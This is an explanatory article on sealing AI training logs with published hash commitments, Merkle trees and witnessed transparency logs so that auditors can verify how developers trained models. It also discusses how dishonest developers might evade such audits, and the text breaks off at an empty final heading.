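# Sealed AI training logs: published hash commitments opened on challenge

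## What does it mean to seal a training log and publish its hash?

A sealed training log is a private record of how a developer trained an AI model, together with a short public value that fixes the record's contents. The developer computes this value, a cryptographic hash, from the record and publishes only the hash. If an auditor later demands part of the record, the developer produces it, and the auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The cryptography is old and well understood, but its use on the training of large models is recent, and most complete designs are still research proposals.

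The scheme addresses a conflict between the two parties, often called the prover and the verifier in the technical literature. The verifier is the auditor, such as a regulator or the other side of a treaty, and wants evidence about how a model was trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, lists facts that an auditor could check from a run's records: how much computation the run used, whether the training text contained code for cybersecurity exploits, and what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning. An outsider can see none of this, because harmless and harmful training use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

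The developer regards its data, weights and methods as trade secrets. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or disproportionately expose sensitive commercial information. Legal requirements have not clearly produced more disclosure. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, before the European Commission could enforce the EU's requirement to summarise training data, some companies met it by writing a paragraph or two.

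The auditor also cannot repeat the training. Shavit notes that this would take as much computation as the original run and would require the data and settings that the developer wants to protect. Small differences in hardware behaviour would also make the two runs diverge.

### What a training run leaves behind

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, in many small successive steps, each computed on a batch of data. The records of this process vary greatly in size.

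The training data takes up far more space than a record of the order in which the run used it. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of failed training jobs on a commercial platform, mentions a public dataset of 30 trillion tokens (word fragments). At four bytes a token, the dataset would fill about 120 terabytes. Split into sequences of 8,192 tokens, it makes about 3.7 billion sequences, and recording their order with an eight-byte index for each takes about 29 gigabytes. If the software shuffles the data from a random seed, the seed and the shuffling code are enough to reproduce the order. The run's settings, such as the learning rate and the model's architecture, take up a few kilobytes of text.

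Checkpoints are far larger. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in training, usually with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the sizes for a model of 166.7 billion parameters. The weights take up 621 GiB at four bytes each, the optimizer state brings the total to 1,863 GiB, and everything else fits into 0.04 GiB. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter because it includes a half-precision copy of the weights. At that size, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would need 14 terabytes.

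An auditor who wants to retrace part of a training run needs the full checkpoint used to resume training. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of a reinforcement-learning run, that checkpoint takes 923 GB, while the weights for running the finished model take about 225 GB. The team saved the checkpoint to the training machine's own disk, which was fast (about 70 seconds per save), and accepted that replacing the machine would destroy it. This is sensible for recovering from a crash but would be useless for an audit a year later.

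Job logs, the messages that machines and software emit while they work, can reach several terabytes a day. At three terabytes a day, a 54-day run, the length of Meta's for Llama 3 405B, would produce about 160 terabytes. Most of this data concerns things such as network links and memory faults, and Jiang and colleagues found only a small part useful even to the engineers who diagnose failures. The logs still have some value as evidence, because Meta's run had 466 failures and an honest account of the run has to explain each interruption.

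Evaluation logs are small by comparison. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) combines them with the data order. Each log entry holds the step number, the identifiers of the documents in that step's batch, the validation scores and a commitment to the updated weights.

The data order, settings, random seeds and checkpoints together form the training transcript, which is the information someone would need to retrace the run.

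### Hashes and salted commitments

A hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, defined in the *Secure Hash Standard* from the US standards institute NIST, accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits and returns a digest of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A 1,863 GiB checkpoint and a one-line settings file both have 32-byte digests, and changing a single bit of either file gives an unrelated digest.

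NIST's *Hash Functions* lists the properties an approved hash function should have. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a randomly chosen digest. Second-preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly take a given input and find a different one with the same digest.

Collision resistance matters most here because the developer writes the records. Before publishing anything, a dishonest developer could search for two versions of a record that share a digest, then later produce whichever version was more convenient. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits against this attack, which means on the order of 2^128 attempts. Finding a replacement that matches the digest of an existing record is harder still. NIST rates SHA-256 against that attack at 256 bits minus a deduction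 for long messages, which leaves about 221 bits for the 1,863 GiB checkpoint.

A hash alone commits the developer to a record but may not keep the record secret. If a log entry contains only a benchmark score from 0 to 100 per cent, given to one decimal place, a competitor could hash all 1,001 possible entries and see which one matches. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this, because it concerns randomly chosen digests and this one comes from a short list. The developer can protect the record by adding a salt, for instance by putting 32 random bytes in front of it and hashing the two together.

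commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ record)

The sign ‖ means that one string of bytes follows the other. Without knowing the salt, the competitor can no longer test a guess. The salt should have a fixed length, or the developer could later claim that the boundary between salt and record lay somewhere else.

The result is a commitment, which the developer opens by revealing the record and the salt. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) defines a commitment scheme as an algorithm Commit(m; ρ) that takes a message m and a uniformly random value ρ and returns a short value. It requires the scheme to be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages, and hiding, meaning that the commitment leaks nothing about the message. For a salted hash, binding depends on collision resistance, and hiding depends on the salt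 staying secret and the hash behaving like a random function. Neither property guarantees that the record is true, since a developer can also commit to a forged checkpoint.

### Opening one record among a million

A long run may produce a million records. Publishing a million commitments is clumsy, and a single hash of the whole log would force the developer to reveal everything in order to reveal anything. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. It is a tree of hashes in which each parent is the hash of its two children, and the single value at the top, the root, commits to every record below. With eight records, whose salted commitments are c1 to c8, the tree looks like this:

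```
                     root
              /                \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   c1   c2   c3   c4      c5   c6   c7   c8
```

The developer publishes the root and nothing else. If the auditor asks for record 3, the developer sends the record, its salt and three sibling hashes: c4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then computes

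1. c3 = H(salt 3 ‖ record 3)
2. h34 = H(c3 ‖ c4)
3. h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
4. root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

and compares the last value with the published root. If the two agree, record 3 stood in third place when the developer published, because any other record there would have produced a different root, barring a collision. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other seven. Careful implementations put one marker byte in front of leaves and another in front of interior nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an interior node as a record.

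Each additional level doubles the number of records and adds one sibling hash to an opening. Twenty levels hold 2^20 = 1,048,576 records, so opening one record among about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Engineers call this short list of hashes an inclusion proof. (The term appears in IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard that also uses "checkpoint" for the state of a public log at some moment, which has nothing to do with saved weights.)

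In a simple hash chain, each new hash covers the previous hash and the next entry. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses one for its training ledger, and its auditor verifies the ledger by recomputing the chain from the first entry to the last. This exposes any later edit, but the auditor needs every entry, so it suits a developer who is willing to reveal the whole log. A Merkle tree instead lets the developer reveal one entry and keep the rest private.

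### The life of a record

Shavit suggests that responsible companies could begin publishing hashed transcripts of their large training runs before any law requires it. Each record passes through the same five steps, whoever runs the scheme.

1. Record. The developer saves the evidence while training runs. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking that a researcher really carried out a reported run, the unit is a segment, a stretch of training between two saved states. For each one the researcher keeps the starting checkpoint, the indices of the batches and the weights at the end. Other designs would rather capture evidence with network taps or snapshots taken on the chip than rely on the developer's own software.

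2. Commit. The developer hashes the records and publishes the root, for example in a transparency log, a public list that can only grow. The timing varies a good deal. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add a signed link at every update, *SciCheck* publishes a root after each epoch (one pass through the data), and *OVIG* (2026), a design for outsourced training, waits until training has ended and then posts two roots. A developer who commits late has had longer to tidy up.

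3. Retain. The records stay with the developer, and the scheme works only as long as they exist. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the developer store them "for as long as needed". *SciCheck* is more frugal: the researcher keeps the segments drawn for checking and deletes the others, whose hashes remain public although nobody can ever open them.

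4. Challenge. The auditor names records, or a random draw picks them. The draw has to come after the commitment, or the developer could do honest work on the chosen segments alone. *SciCheck* therefore takes its randomness from something that does not yet exist when the researcher commits, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

5. Check. The auditor recomputes the commitment and follows the path to the root, which establishes that the opened record is the one committed. Whether it is truthful is a separate matter, and for training segments the usual test is replay. The checker restores the starting checkpoint, reruns the segment's steps on the committed batches and measures how far the outcome lies from the committed end. Shavit would do this inside a "trusted cluster", a set of isolated machines that both sides trust, so that the auditor never sees the raw data.

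Liu and Sharma have built and measured a system like this. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, they report at most 1.19 times the normal running time and 1.11 times the memory. That model is about one-eightieth the size of the one in the Olmo inventory. Shavit and Cankaya offer designs on paper, and both invite others to look for flaws.

A developer that seals its logs keeps them, whereas depositing them with a third party would put readable records in someone else's hands. In Cankaya's design, the logs stay inside the monitored facility even when the auditor issues a challenge. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the auditor that a statement about the committed records is true without opening any of them. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, rates training as substantially harder to prove than running a finished model, and Liu and Sharma judge existing proofs of training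 usually too slow to be practical.

### Why occasional openings might be enough

An auditor who opens a few records will miss most isolated falsifications. The case for doing so anyway depends on the developer being a covert adversary, a party willing to cheat only if it expects to escape detection.

The idea comes from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), which studies joint computation between parties that distrust each other. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that participants follow the protocol but try to learn extra information from what they receive, or that they will do anything at all. Protocols built on the first assumption protect too little in practice, and those built on the second were very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought that companies, politicians and diplomats usually fall in between, because being caught cheating would embarrass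 them. Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1. If a party follows a strategy that would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p.

One of their protocols gets its ε from a check that resembles an audit. One party prepares several scrambled copies of a circuit, and the other opens all but one to see whether they were built correctly. If one of ten copies is bad, it escapes detection only if it is the one left closed. With a second safeguard of matching strength, ε is about 0.9 for ten copies and one half for three.

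Training records can't be checked as thoroughly. If a developer falsifies one record in a million and the auditor opens ten thousand at random, the chance of finding the false one is 1 per cent. That could still deter cheating under Cankaya's condition that the likelihood of detection times the loss from exposure must exceed the expected gain. At 1 per cent, the loss must be more than a hundred times the gain. This is plausible for a company that would lose its licence or a state that would wreck a treaty, but much less so where the penalty is a modest fine.

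The deterrent also weakens if a developer expects to be able to pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch can result from fraud, a faulty memory bit or a bug in the checking software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. But if the auditor treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system for its typical false alarms and agree beforehand on a procedure that attributes each mismatch to error or malice.

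## What goes into the record, and who writes it?

An auditor can only challenge records that exist, so if a developer trains on forbidden data for a week and leaves that week out of the log, every record the auditor opens will still match its commitment. Who or what writes the records therefore matters as much as the hashing.

Designs for sealed logs take their records from three sources. The developer's training software has access to every batch and setting, but the developer controls it. Firmware, the low-level program that runs a chip beneath the developer's code, normally comes from the chipmaker and could record a run that the developer didn't want to report. A device on the data centre's network can be separate from the developer's machines, but it records only the traffic that passes through it.

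### The developer's training software

Training software could log almost anything, so the main obstacle is hashing speed. A hash function such as SHA-256 works in steps that each depend on the one before, so it can't use the thousands of simultaneous calculations that make GPUs fast. The GPUs training the model would sit idle while an ordinary hash processed hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

AFTune, a system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built for cloud fine-tuning, spreads the work across the GPU. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The cloud provider does the training and keeps the weights secret, so it is in the developer's position, and the client who pays for the job is in the auditor's. To commit to a tensor (a large array of numbers, such as one layer's weights), AFTune does the following:

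1. It lays the tensor out as one long row and cuts it into chunks of equal size, 4,096 numbers each for the largest model tested.
2. The GPU hashes all the chunks at once, each in its own thread.
3. The CPU joins the chunk hashes in order and hashes the result.

commitment = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

A tensor of about four million numbers gives 1,024 chunks, which leaves the CPU only 32 kilobytes to hash. Even swapping two chunks changes the commitment. The formula has no salt. This matters little for unpredictable tensors, but anyone with a copy of an openly available model could hash it and check whether the provider started from it.

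AFTune commits to training in blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few steps. It hashes the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block. At every step, it also hashes the intermediate results (activations) that one group of layers passes forward to the next and the error signals (gradients) that pass back. With these values, an auditor can later recompute one block without loading the rest of the model.

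Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples took 114.9 seconds without AFTune. AFTune added 11 per cent to that time with blocks of four layers by sixteen steps, and 28 per cent with blocks of two layers by four steps. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B it added 18 to 36 per cent. Hashing typically caused most of the delay, because training stops until the GPU has finished it. These runs used a simple optimizer, SGD. AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every weight, and switching to it raised the overhead on Llama from 21 to 33 per cent at the middle block size. The Olmo checkpoint described earlier also holds twice as much optimizer state as weights, so the AdamW figure is the better guide to large training runs.

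The provider computes these hashes itself, but Jin and colleagues argue that they are still useful because every block begins where a neighbouring block ends, and the chain leads back to values the provider can't adjust to suit the job. One is a hash of the base model, which the provider must publish before it signs any contract. The others are hashes of the training data, which the client computes. A developer training its own model from scratch has no such fixed values, because it chooses both the starting weights and the data.

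*Training Witnesses* deals with whole training runs and avoids hashing the full weights at every step. Liu and Sharma have the software write one record for each update. An opening record fixes the starting weights, the optimizer state and the compiled program that performs an update. Each later record contains

- a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update
- a hash of the optimizer state before and after
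- two kinds of hash of the data batch
- the hash of the previous record
- a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check.

The system signs each record with a new key, which it derives by hashing the old one. Someone who steals the current key can't recover earlier keys from it, so they can't re-sign earlier records, provided the old keys have been deleted.

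The fingerprint of the weights is a projection. The system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q that has far fewer columns, and hashes the product:

fingerprint = H(θQ)

If a row of θ has 4,096 weights and Q has 41 columns, multiplying by Q reduces the row to 41 numbers. A dishonest developer could look for changes to the weights that leave those numbers the same. Liu and Sharma prove that if Q is generated from random numbers, any such change must alter more weights in a row than Q has columns, which here means at least 42.

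That guarantee is weak for small changes. When the system replays an update to check it, it compares the fingerprint, the full optimizer state and one weight chosen at random. If it checks 1 per cent of updates in a model of 2.02 billion parameters, a hidden change to 42 weights in a single update would have about two chances in ten billion of being detected. The case for the fingerprint therefore rests more on experiment. On a model of 100 million parameters, the two researchers searched for changes that would alter its answers to chosen malicious text, preserve its behaviour on training text and leave the projection unchanged. The fingerprint exposed every modified model they report from this search. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one small model and one method of attack.

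The record includes two kinds of hash of the data. An ordinary cryptographic hash of the whole batch fixes exactly what went into the update. A faster rolling hash covers every sequence of L consecutive tokens, where L is the length of the shortest passage that counts as a sample. Anyone with a text can compute its rolling hashes and look for them in the record to show whether the text was in the declared data. Liu and Sharma use rolling hashes in a public leaderboard that compares each training run's hashes with a library of known datasets.

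This is useful for researchers but awkward for a secretive company, because a competitor could test guesses about its data in the same way. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a forbidden text that a developer had paraphrased or translated. The hashes also take up a lot of space, because there is one for nearly every token. At eight bytes each, the hashes for the 30-trillion-token dataset mentioned earlier would fill 240 terabytes, twice as much as the text.

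Liu and Sharma measured the overhead mentioned earlier on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, with 1 per cent of updates replayed. Running time was at most 1.19 times as long, and memory use at most 1.11 times as high. The system saves memory by copying the optimizer state to the host computer and, when needed, recovering the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. It also does much of its copying while the GPUs are waiting for each other, so the result may not carry over to other setups. If the factor of 1.19 held on a large cluster, a 54-day run would last about 64 days. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

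All of this runs on the developer's own machine. An obfuscated program, scrambled to hide its workings, holds the signing keys and measures the rest of the system. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge this program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. Their security proofs allow for a stronger design, in which the program produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but the fast implementation relies on the obfuscation. Some of the checking code also shares a Python session with the developer's code, and they describe their protection of that session as "best-effort". A developer who extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never happened. That may be an acceptable risk for an academic leaderboard, but a state trying to evade a treaty would have far greater resources and motive.

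Even if the program holds, a dishonest developer could leave out

- A whole run. The record covers only training that the developer chooses to put through the software.
- Training before the record begins. The developer could train on forbidden data first and present the result as its starting weights. *Training Witnesses* makes no claim about what those weights contain and relies on the auditor to inspect them, which is difficult when they are billions of unexplained numbers. Shavit suggests requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short random seed, so that the auditor can generate them again.
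- Training after the record ends. An auditor can discover this by comparing the released model with the last recorded checkpoint, but needs access to the released weights to do so.

The developer could also try to hide training data inside the update program, which the record treats as code. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the compiled program for this reason.

### Firmware on the chips

A run that bypasses the recording software still has to use chips. Shavit's 2023 proposal takes advantage of this. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of the weights, known as a shard. At random moments the firmware would

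1. pause the chip
2. copy the shard to the host computer, which saves it in the developer's own storage
3. hash the shard, using the chip's processing power
4. store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the auditor trusts.

If the hash goes to a server, the chip can't resume until the server confirms receipt. Snapshots have to happen at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one.

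In his worked example, Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. He projects that a trillion-parameter model would occupy about 4,030 H100 chips for a year. At that rate, the cluster would take about 400 snapshots a day, or one every three and a half minutes. The chips work in step, so pausing one for a snapshot may hold up all the others, which he warns could become expensive.

An auditor can't learn much from the hash of a single shard, so the developer also has to supply the training transcript that led to it, or at first only a hash of the transcript. The data, settings and random seed almost entirely determine the millions or billions of numbers in a shard, so a developer would struggle to find an innocent run that produced the same numbers. The auditor can also replay parts of the transcript to test whether it leads to the snapshot. The developer has to keep transcripts for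 small runs too, because a shard alone doesn't reveal how large a run it came from.

Shavit considers such forgeries implausible but doesn't prove them impossible. A developer could crudely claim that the shard was the random starting state of a run that hadn't begun, which is another reason to require a seed. Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to its data and settings before training, and that the firmware log this commitment. The developer would then have to decide on any false account before knowing which weights the firmware would capture. This method doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.

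A dishonest developer would have several ways to keep training out of the firmware's record:

- Use exempt chips. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these jobs from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee covers only those that the developer lets the auditor monitor.
- Use old chips or old firmware. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. On newer chips, a developer could reinstall a version without logging, or put off the update until just before an inspection. The chip would need to block older versions and report the date of each update.
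- Point the firmware at the wrong memory. Different training programs keep their weights in different places. The firmware could also save a copy of the running code, so that the auditor can work out later where the weights were.
- Collude with the chipmaker. The company that writes the firmware could include a hidden way to turn logging off, which is a serious worry when the developer is a state with its own chip industry.
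- Tamper with the chip. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat its protections, so auditors would have to inspect a random sample of chips for damage.

Some of the components exist. Shavit cites a similar mechanism, the signed firmware that Nvidia has used to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. By 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that verifies its firmware. Other work tests what a chip holds in memory. SAGE, a system that Cankaya lists, runs a checksum that keeps the whole GPU busy while a protected program on the host computer times the answer. A late answer suggests that the GPU had to fetch data from elsewhere. Amodo Design, an engineering group, has begun experiments on verified memory wiping, in which an auditor fills a machine's memory with random data and then checks that the data is still there.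 These methods test only what is in memory when the check runs, so they would miss a covert run a month earlier, which a saved snapshot could catch.

Cankaya doubts that the recorder should be in the chips, at least between rival states, and recommends making research on chips that both sides would trust a much lower priority. Researchers have built a hardware trojan by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The visible layout stays the same, so the trojan is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also notes that in nuclear arms control, three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

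### A device on the network

Cankaya's alternative is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 network devices to tap, timestamp and capture its exchange's traffic.

For AI, he proposes tapping the link that connects a group of servers to the outside world. The tap would group packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and hash each group. It would read the packets' addressing information but never interpret their contents, so it wouldn't distinguish a user's prompt from a software update. This keeps the device simple enough to build from fixed circuits, with no software for either side to attack.

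The developer keeps its own copy of the traffic and receives the same stream of hashes as the auditor, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The tap doesn't attach timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The developer's equipment also receives and re-sends the optical signal to remove anything hidden in the light, and the tap's owner checks that the hashes come through unchanged.

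An auditor who has only a long list of hashes can't tell what they refer to. A file may be spread over several packet groups, and a group may contain pieces of several files, so the auditor would have to demand a long interval of traffic and hope that it contained something complete. The developer can therefore provide a manifest, which states, for example, that the hashes in a certain range cover the answer to a particular user request. The developer can also keep a more detailed private version, including the tokens, for use during an audit.

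The auditor can check the manifest by issuing a challenge. The checking equipment then reassembles the traffic, confirms that it matches the hashes, and compares it with the label. A false label may send the auditor to the wrong place at first, but it doesn't remove anything from the record, because the auditor already has the hashes. A developer who has deleted the traffic behind a challenged hash fails the challenge.

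Taps work better for inference (running a finished model) than for training. A model serving users can run on a self-contained group of a few hundred chips. Prompts and answers pass over one link with modest traffic, and both are text an auditor can interpret. Training is harder to tap because most of the important traffic travels between the chips.

One is the volume of data. After each step the chips combine their gradients, and a gradient has one number for every weight. For the Olmo model described earlier, that is 621 GiB for each copy of the model. The text behind the step takes up roughly one twenty-thousandth as much, about 33 megabytes for a thousand sequences of 8,192 tokens. The exchange is also sensitive to delay, so a device that inspects or cleans the traffic would slow the whole run.

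Gradients also mean little on their own, so the auditor would need the tokens and a manifest to interpret them. The alternative is to draw the boundary around the entire training cluster and tap only what goes in and out. This avoids the heavy traffic inside the cluster but leaves the individual training steps out of the record.

Cankaya expects that taps inside a training cluster would have to copy random samples of the light in the cables. Amodo Design is investigating whether simple optical splitters can do this at the speeds of modern AI networks. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed with minimal logic, and the scheme for cross-checking the hashes still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it.

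The design assumes that monitored servers can communicate only over the tapped link, so messages sent through a hidden cable or radio transmitter would go unrecorded. Cankaya therefore adds inspections of the cabling, sensors for radio and sound, and control over who enters the building. A developer could also train in a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about, or do part of the work inside the boundary and send out nothing that reveals it. His optional defence against hidden work inside the boundary is to challenge the servers' memory directly, which requires more equipment closer to the machines.

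In both designs, the developer still writes the informative part of the record. The firmware produces hashes of weights, which the developer explains with a transcript, and the tap produces hashes of traffic, which the developer explains with a manifest. The hashes limit which explanations the developer can give.

### How much one hash covers

The amount of data behind each hash determines what an auditor can ask for later.

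| One hash covers | Example | What the auditor can request later |
|---|---|---|
| A whole run | A single hash of the finished log | The entire log or nothing |
| A segment, with one root per epoch | *SciCheck* | A particular segment, if the researcher has kept it |
| One update | Liu and Sharma | The batch used at any step, and the weights wherever the developer saved a checkpoint |
| A boundary tensor of a block | Jin and colleagues | The inputs, outputs and weights of a few layers over a few steps |
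| One chip's shard at a random moment | Shavit | That shard and the transcript that led to it |
| A group of packets | Cankaya | The traffic in a given interval |

The developer separately chooses how often to publish. It could hash every step, put the hashes into a Merkle tree and publish a single root when training ends. The auditor could then open any step, but would have no evidence that the record of step 1,000 existed before the last day of the run. Publishing a root per epoch helps only if there are several epochs. Many language models go through most of their data just once, so this would amount to one root for the whole run.

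Suppose an auditor hears that a developer trained on code for cyberattacks one afternoon. If the record has a hash for every update, the auditor can ask for the batches from that afternoon's steps or search the rolling hashes for a known piece of code. If the record has hashes of packet groups, the auditor can ask for that afternoon's traffic, but it will include the training data only if the data crossed the tapped link then. Servers often load data in advance, so the auditor might need the previous day's traffic.

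A hash for every update also doesn't guarantee that the auditor can replay every update. *Training Witnesses* performs its replays during training and then frees the memory that held the old state. Afterwards the auditor can verify the signed result of a replay, but would need a full checkpoint from that point in the run to repeat it.

Hashing smaller blocks adds more overhead. In the AFTune tests, going from blocks of four layers by eight steps to blocks of two by four raised the overhead on Qwen3-14B from 17 to 28 per cent. For network taps, Cankaya leaves the number of packets per hash for the two sides to agree on. A fully used link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes every second. One 32-byte hash per megabyte would take up about 12.6 terabytes a year, and one per gigabyte only 12.6 gigabytes. With one hash per gigabyte, though, the developer would have to produce a whole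 gigabyte of traffic for a check on a single prompt. A Merkle tree within each group would allow smaller openings, but it would need extra circuitry in a device that Cankaya wants to keep as simple as possible.

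## Where are the hashes published, and can they be rewritten?

A published hash holds a developer to a record only if the developer can't later replace the hash. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to swap the batch it used at step 1,000 for a harmless one could commit to the new batch, rebuild the Merkle tree above it and replace the published root, and every opening would then succeed.

The date matters as well, because a developer that could backdate a hash could wait for the auditor's random draw and then claim to have committed before it.

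### A web page, an auditor's server or a timestamp

The simplest place to publish a hash is the developer's own web page. Anyone can read it there, but the developer can change the hashes and their dates, or show an auditor a different version from the one everyone else sees. The main safeguard is that other people may keep copies. A reader who saved the page can notice later that an entry has changed, but can prove it to others only if the developer signed the page or a trusted archive holds the same copy.

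The hashes can be stored on an auditor's server, outside the developer's control. Shavit's chips would send their snapshot hashes to such a server, and in Cankaya's design the auditor receives hashes straight from the network tap. An auditor with its own copy can notice a change without a public list, but it may struggle to convince anyone else. If the developer replies that the auditor altered its copy, a court or a third country can't tell who is right unless each side signed what it sent and received.

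A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time and returns the result, called a token, to the developer. The service never sees the record, and the developer can't backdate a token without the service's signing key or its help. But a token proves only that a hash existed by a certain time. A developer could get tokens for both an honest data order and a doctored one on the same day, then show the auditor whichever suited it, and the auditor would have no sign that the other token existed.

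An operator can use these places together. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft proposal for logging the decisions of deployed AI systems, suggests that operators publish a log's root every hour or every day to outside systems, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain. If an operator later altered entries and rebuilt the log, the new root would not match the ones already published.

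### How a transparency log works

The operator of a transparency log has to prove that its list has only ever grown, so it arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. The developer also arranges its private records of a training run in a Merkle tree, and the root of that tree becomes a single entry in the log's tree, next to entries from other developers.

Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, shows how to add such a log to a public directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. Its parts would work in the same way for training records:

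1. Signed root. After adding entries, the operator signs the new root and the number of entries in the list.
2. Inclusion proof. The operator gives the submitter the hashes that connect its entry to the signed root. Anyone can check them without contacting the log again.
3. Consistency proof. The operator shows that the new list contains the whole of the old list, in the same order, with any additions at the end.
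4. Cosignatures. Outside parties called witnesses check the consistency proof and add their own signatures to the root.

The consistency proof is the part that prevents rewriting. Take the eight-leaf tree described earlier, and let its leaves now be log entries. An auditor saved the signed root when the log had six entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The two roots are

old root = H(h1234 ‖ h56)

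new root = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78))

The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor calculates both roots from them. If the results match the saved root and the new one, the first six entries are unchanged. Altering, deleting or reordering any of them would have changed h1234 or h56, which would then no longer produce the old root. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for logs of website certificates, shows that a proof for n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For a log of a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256.

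These proofs show readers that the list they see has only grown, but not that everyone sees the same list. An operator could keep two trees, one with the developer's original root for the auditor and another with a replacement root for the public. Both would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their design and conclude that readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

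An operator who splits the list in this way has to keep up the deception permanently, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees again. For that reason, IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for logs of messaging keys, calls such a fork permanent and easily detectable. Readers on both sides of the fork still have to compare their roots to detect it.

Services called witnesses do this comparison routinely. A witness stores the last root it signed for each log and never examines the entries, so it needs few resources to run. When the operator asks it to cosign a new root, the witness signs only if the consistency proof shows that the new list extends the old one. Readers reject any root that lacks enough cosignatures.

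Valsorda's directory requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs drawn from three witnesses have a member in common, so an operator can't get two conflicting trees cosigned unless some witness signs both. Two readers who rely on the same pool of witnesses are sure to share one only if the numbers of cosignatures they require add up to more than the size of the pool. Valsorda notes that if ordinary readers accept 3 cosignatures out of 10, whoever monitors the log has to see at least 8. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, another log project, described the worst case, in which two readers trust entirely different witnesses and the operator can show each a different tree without anyone noticing.

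Sharing one witness doesn't help if that witness is dishonest. Valsorda's company, Geomys, runs both the directory's log and one of the three witnesses. In principle, it could cosign two different trees, then get Google's TrustFabric team to cosign one and the VPN company Mullvad to cosign the other. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but a developer that runs its own log shouldn't also run a witness that counts towards the required number.

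Each cosignature also includes the time the witness signed. Valsorda uses this timestamp to stop an operator from hiding recent entries by serving an old root. The timestamp would also give a training commitment a date that doesn't depend on the developer or the log's operator.

Independent witnesses are still scarce. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, built from open-source hardware and placed with trusted custodians, but one organisation, TrustFabric, vouches for all of them. In April 2026, transparency.dev still listed TrustFabric's cloud-based production witness as in preparation.

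| Place | Who could change the hash unnoticed | Whose clock sets the date | What the developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's web page | The developer, unless readers kept copies | The developer's | Earlier versions of the page |
| Auditor's server | The auditor, unless the developer has a signed receipt | The auditor's | Nothing it has sent to the auditor |
| Timestamping service | Nobody without the service's key | The service's | Tokens for other versions of the record |
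| Transparency log with witnesses | The operator, with the help of dishonest witnesses | The witnesses' | Nothing it has submitted to the log |

### Certificate logs and their readers

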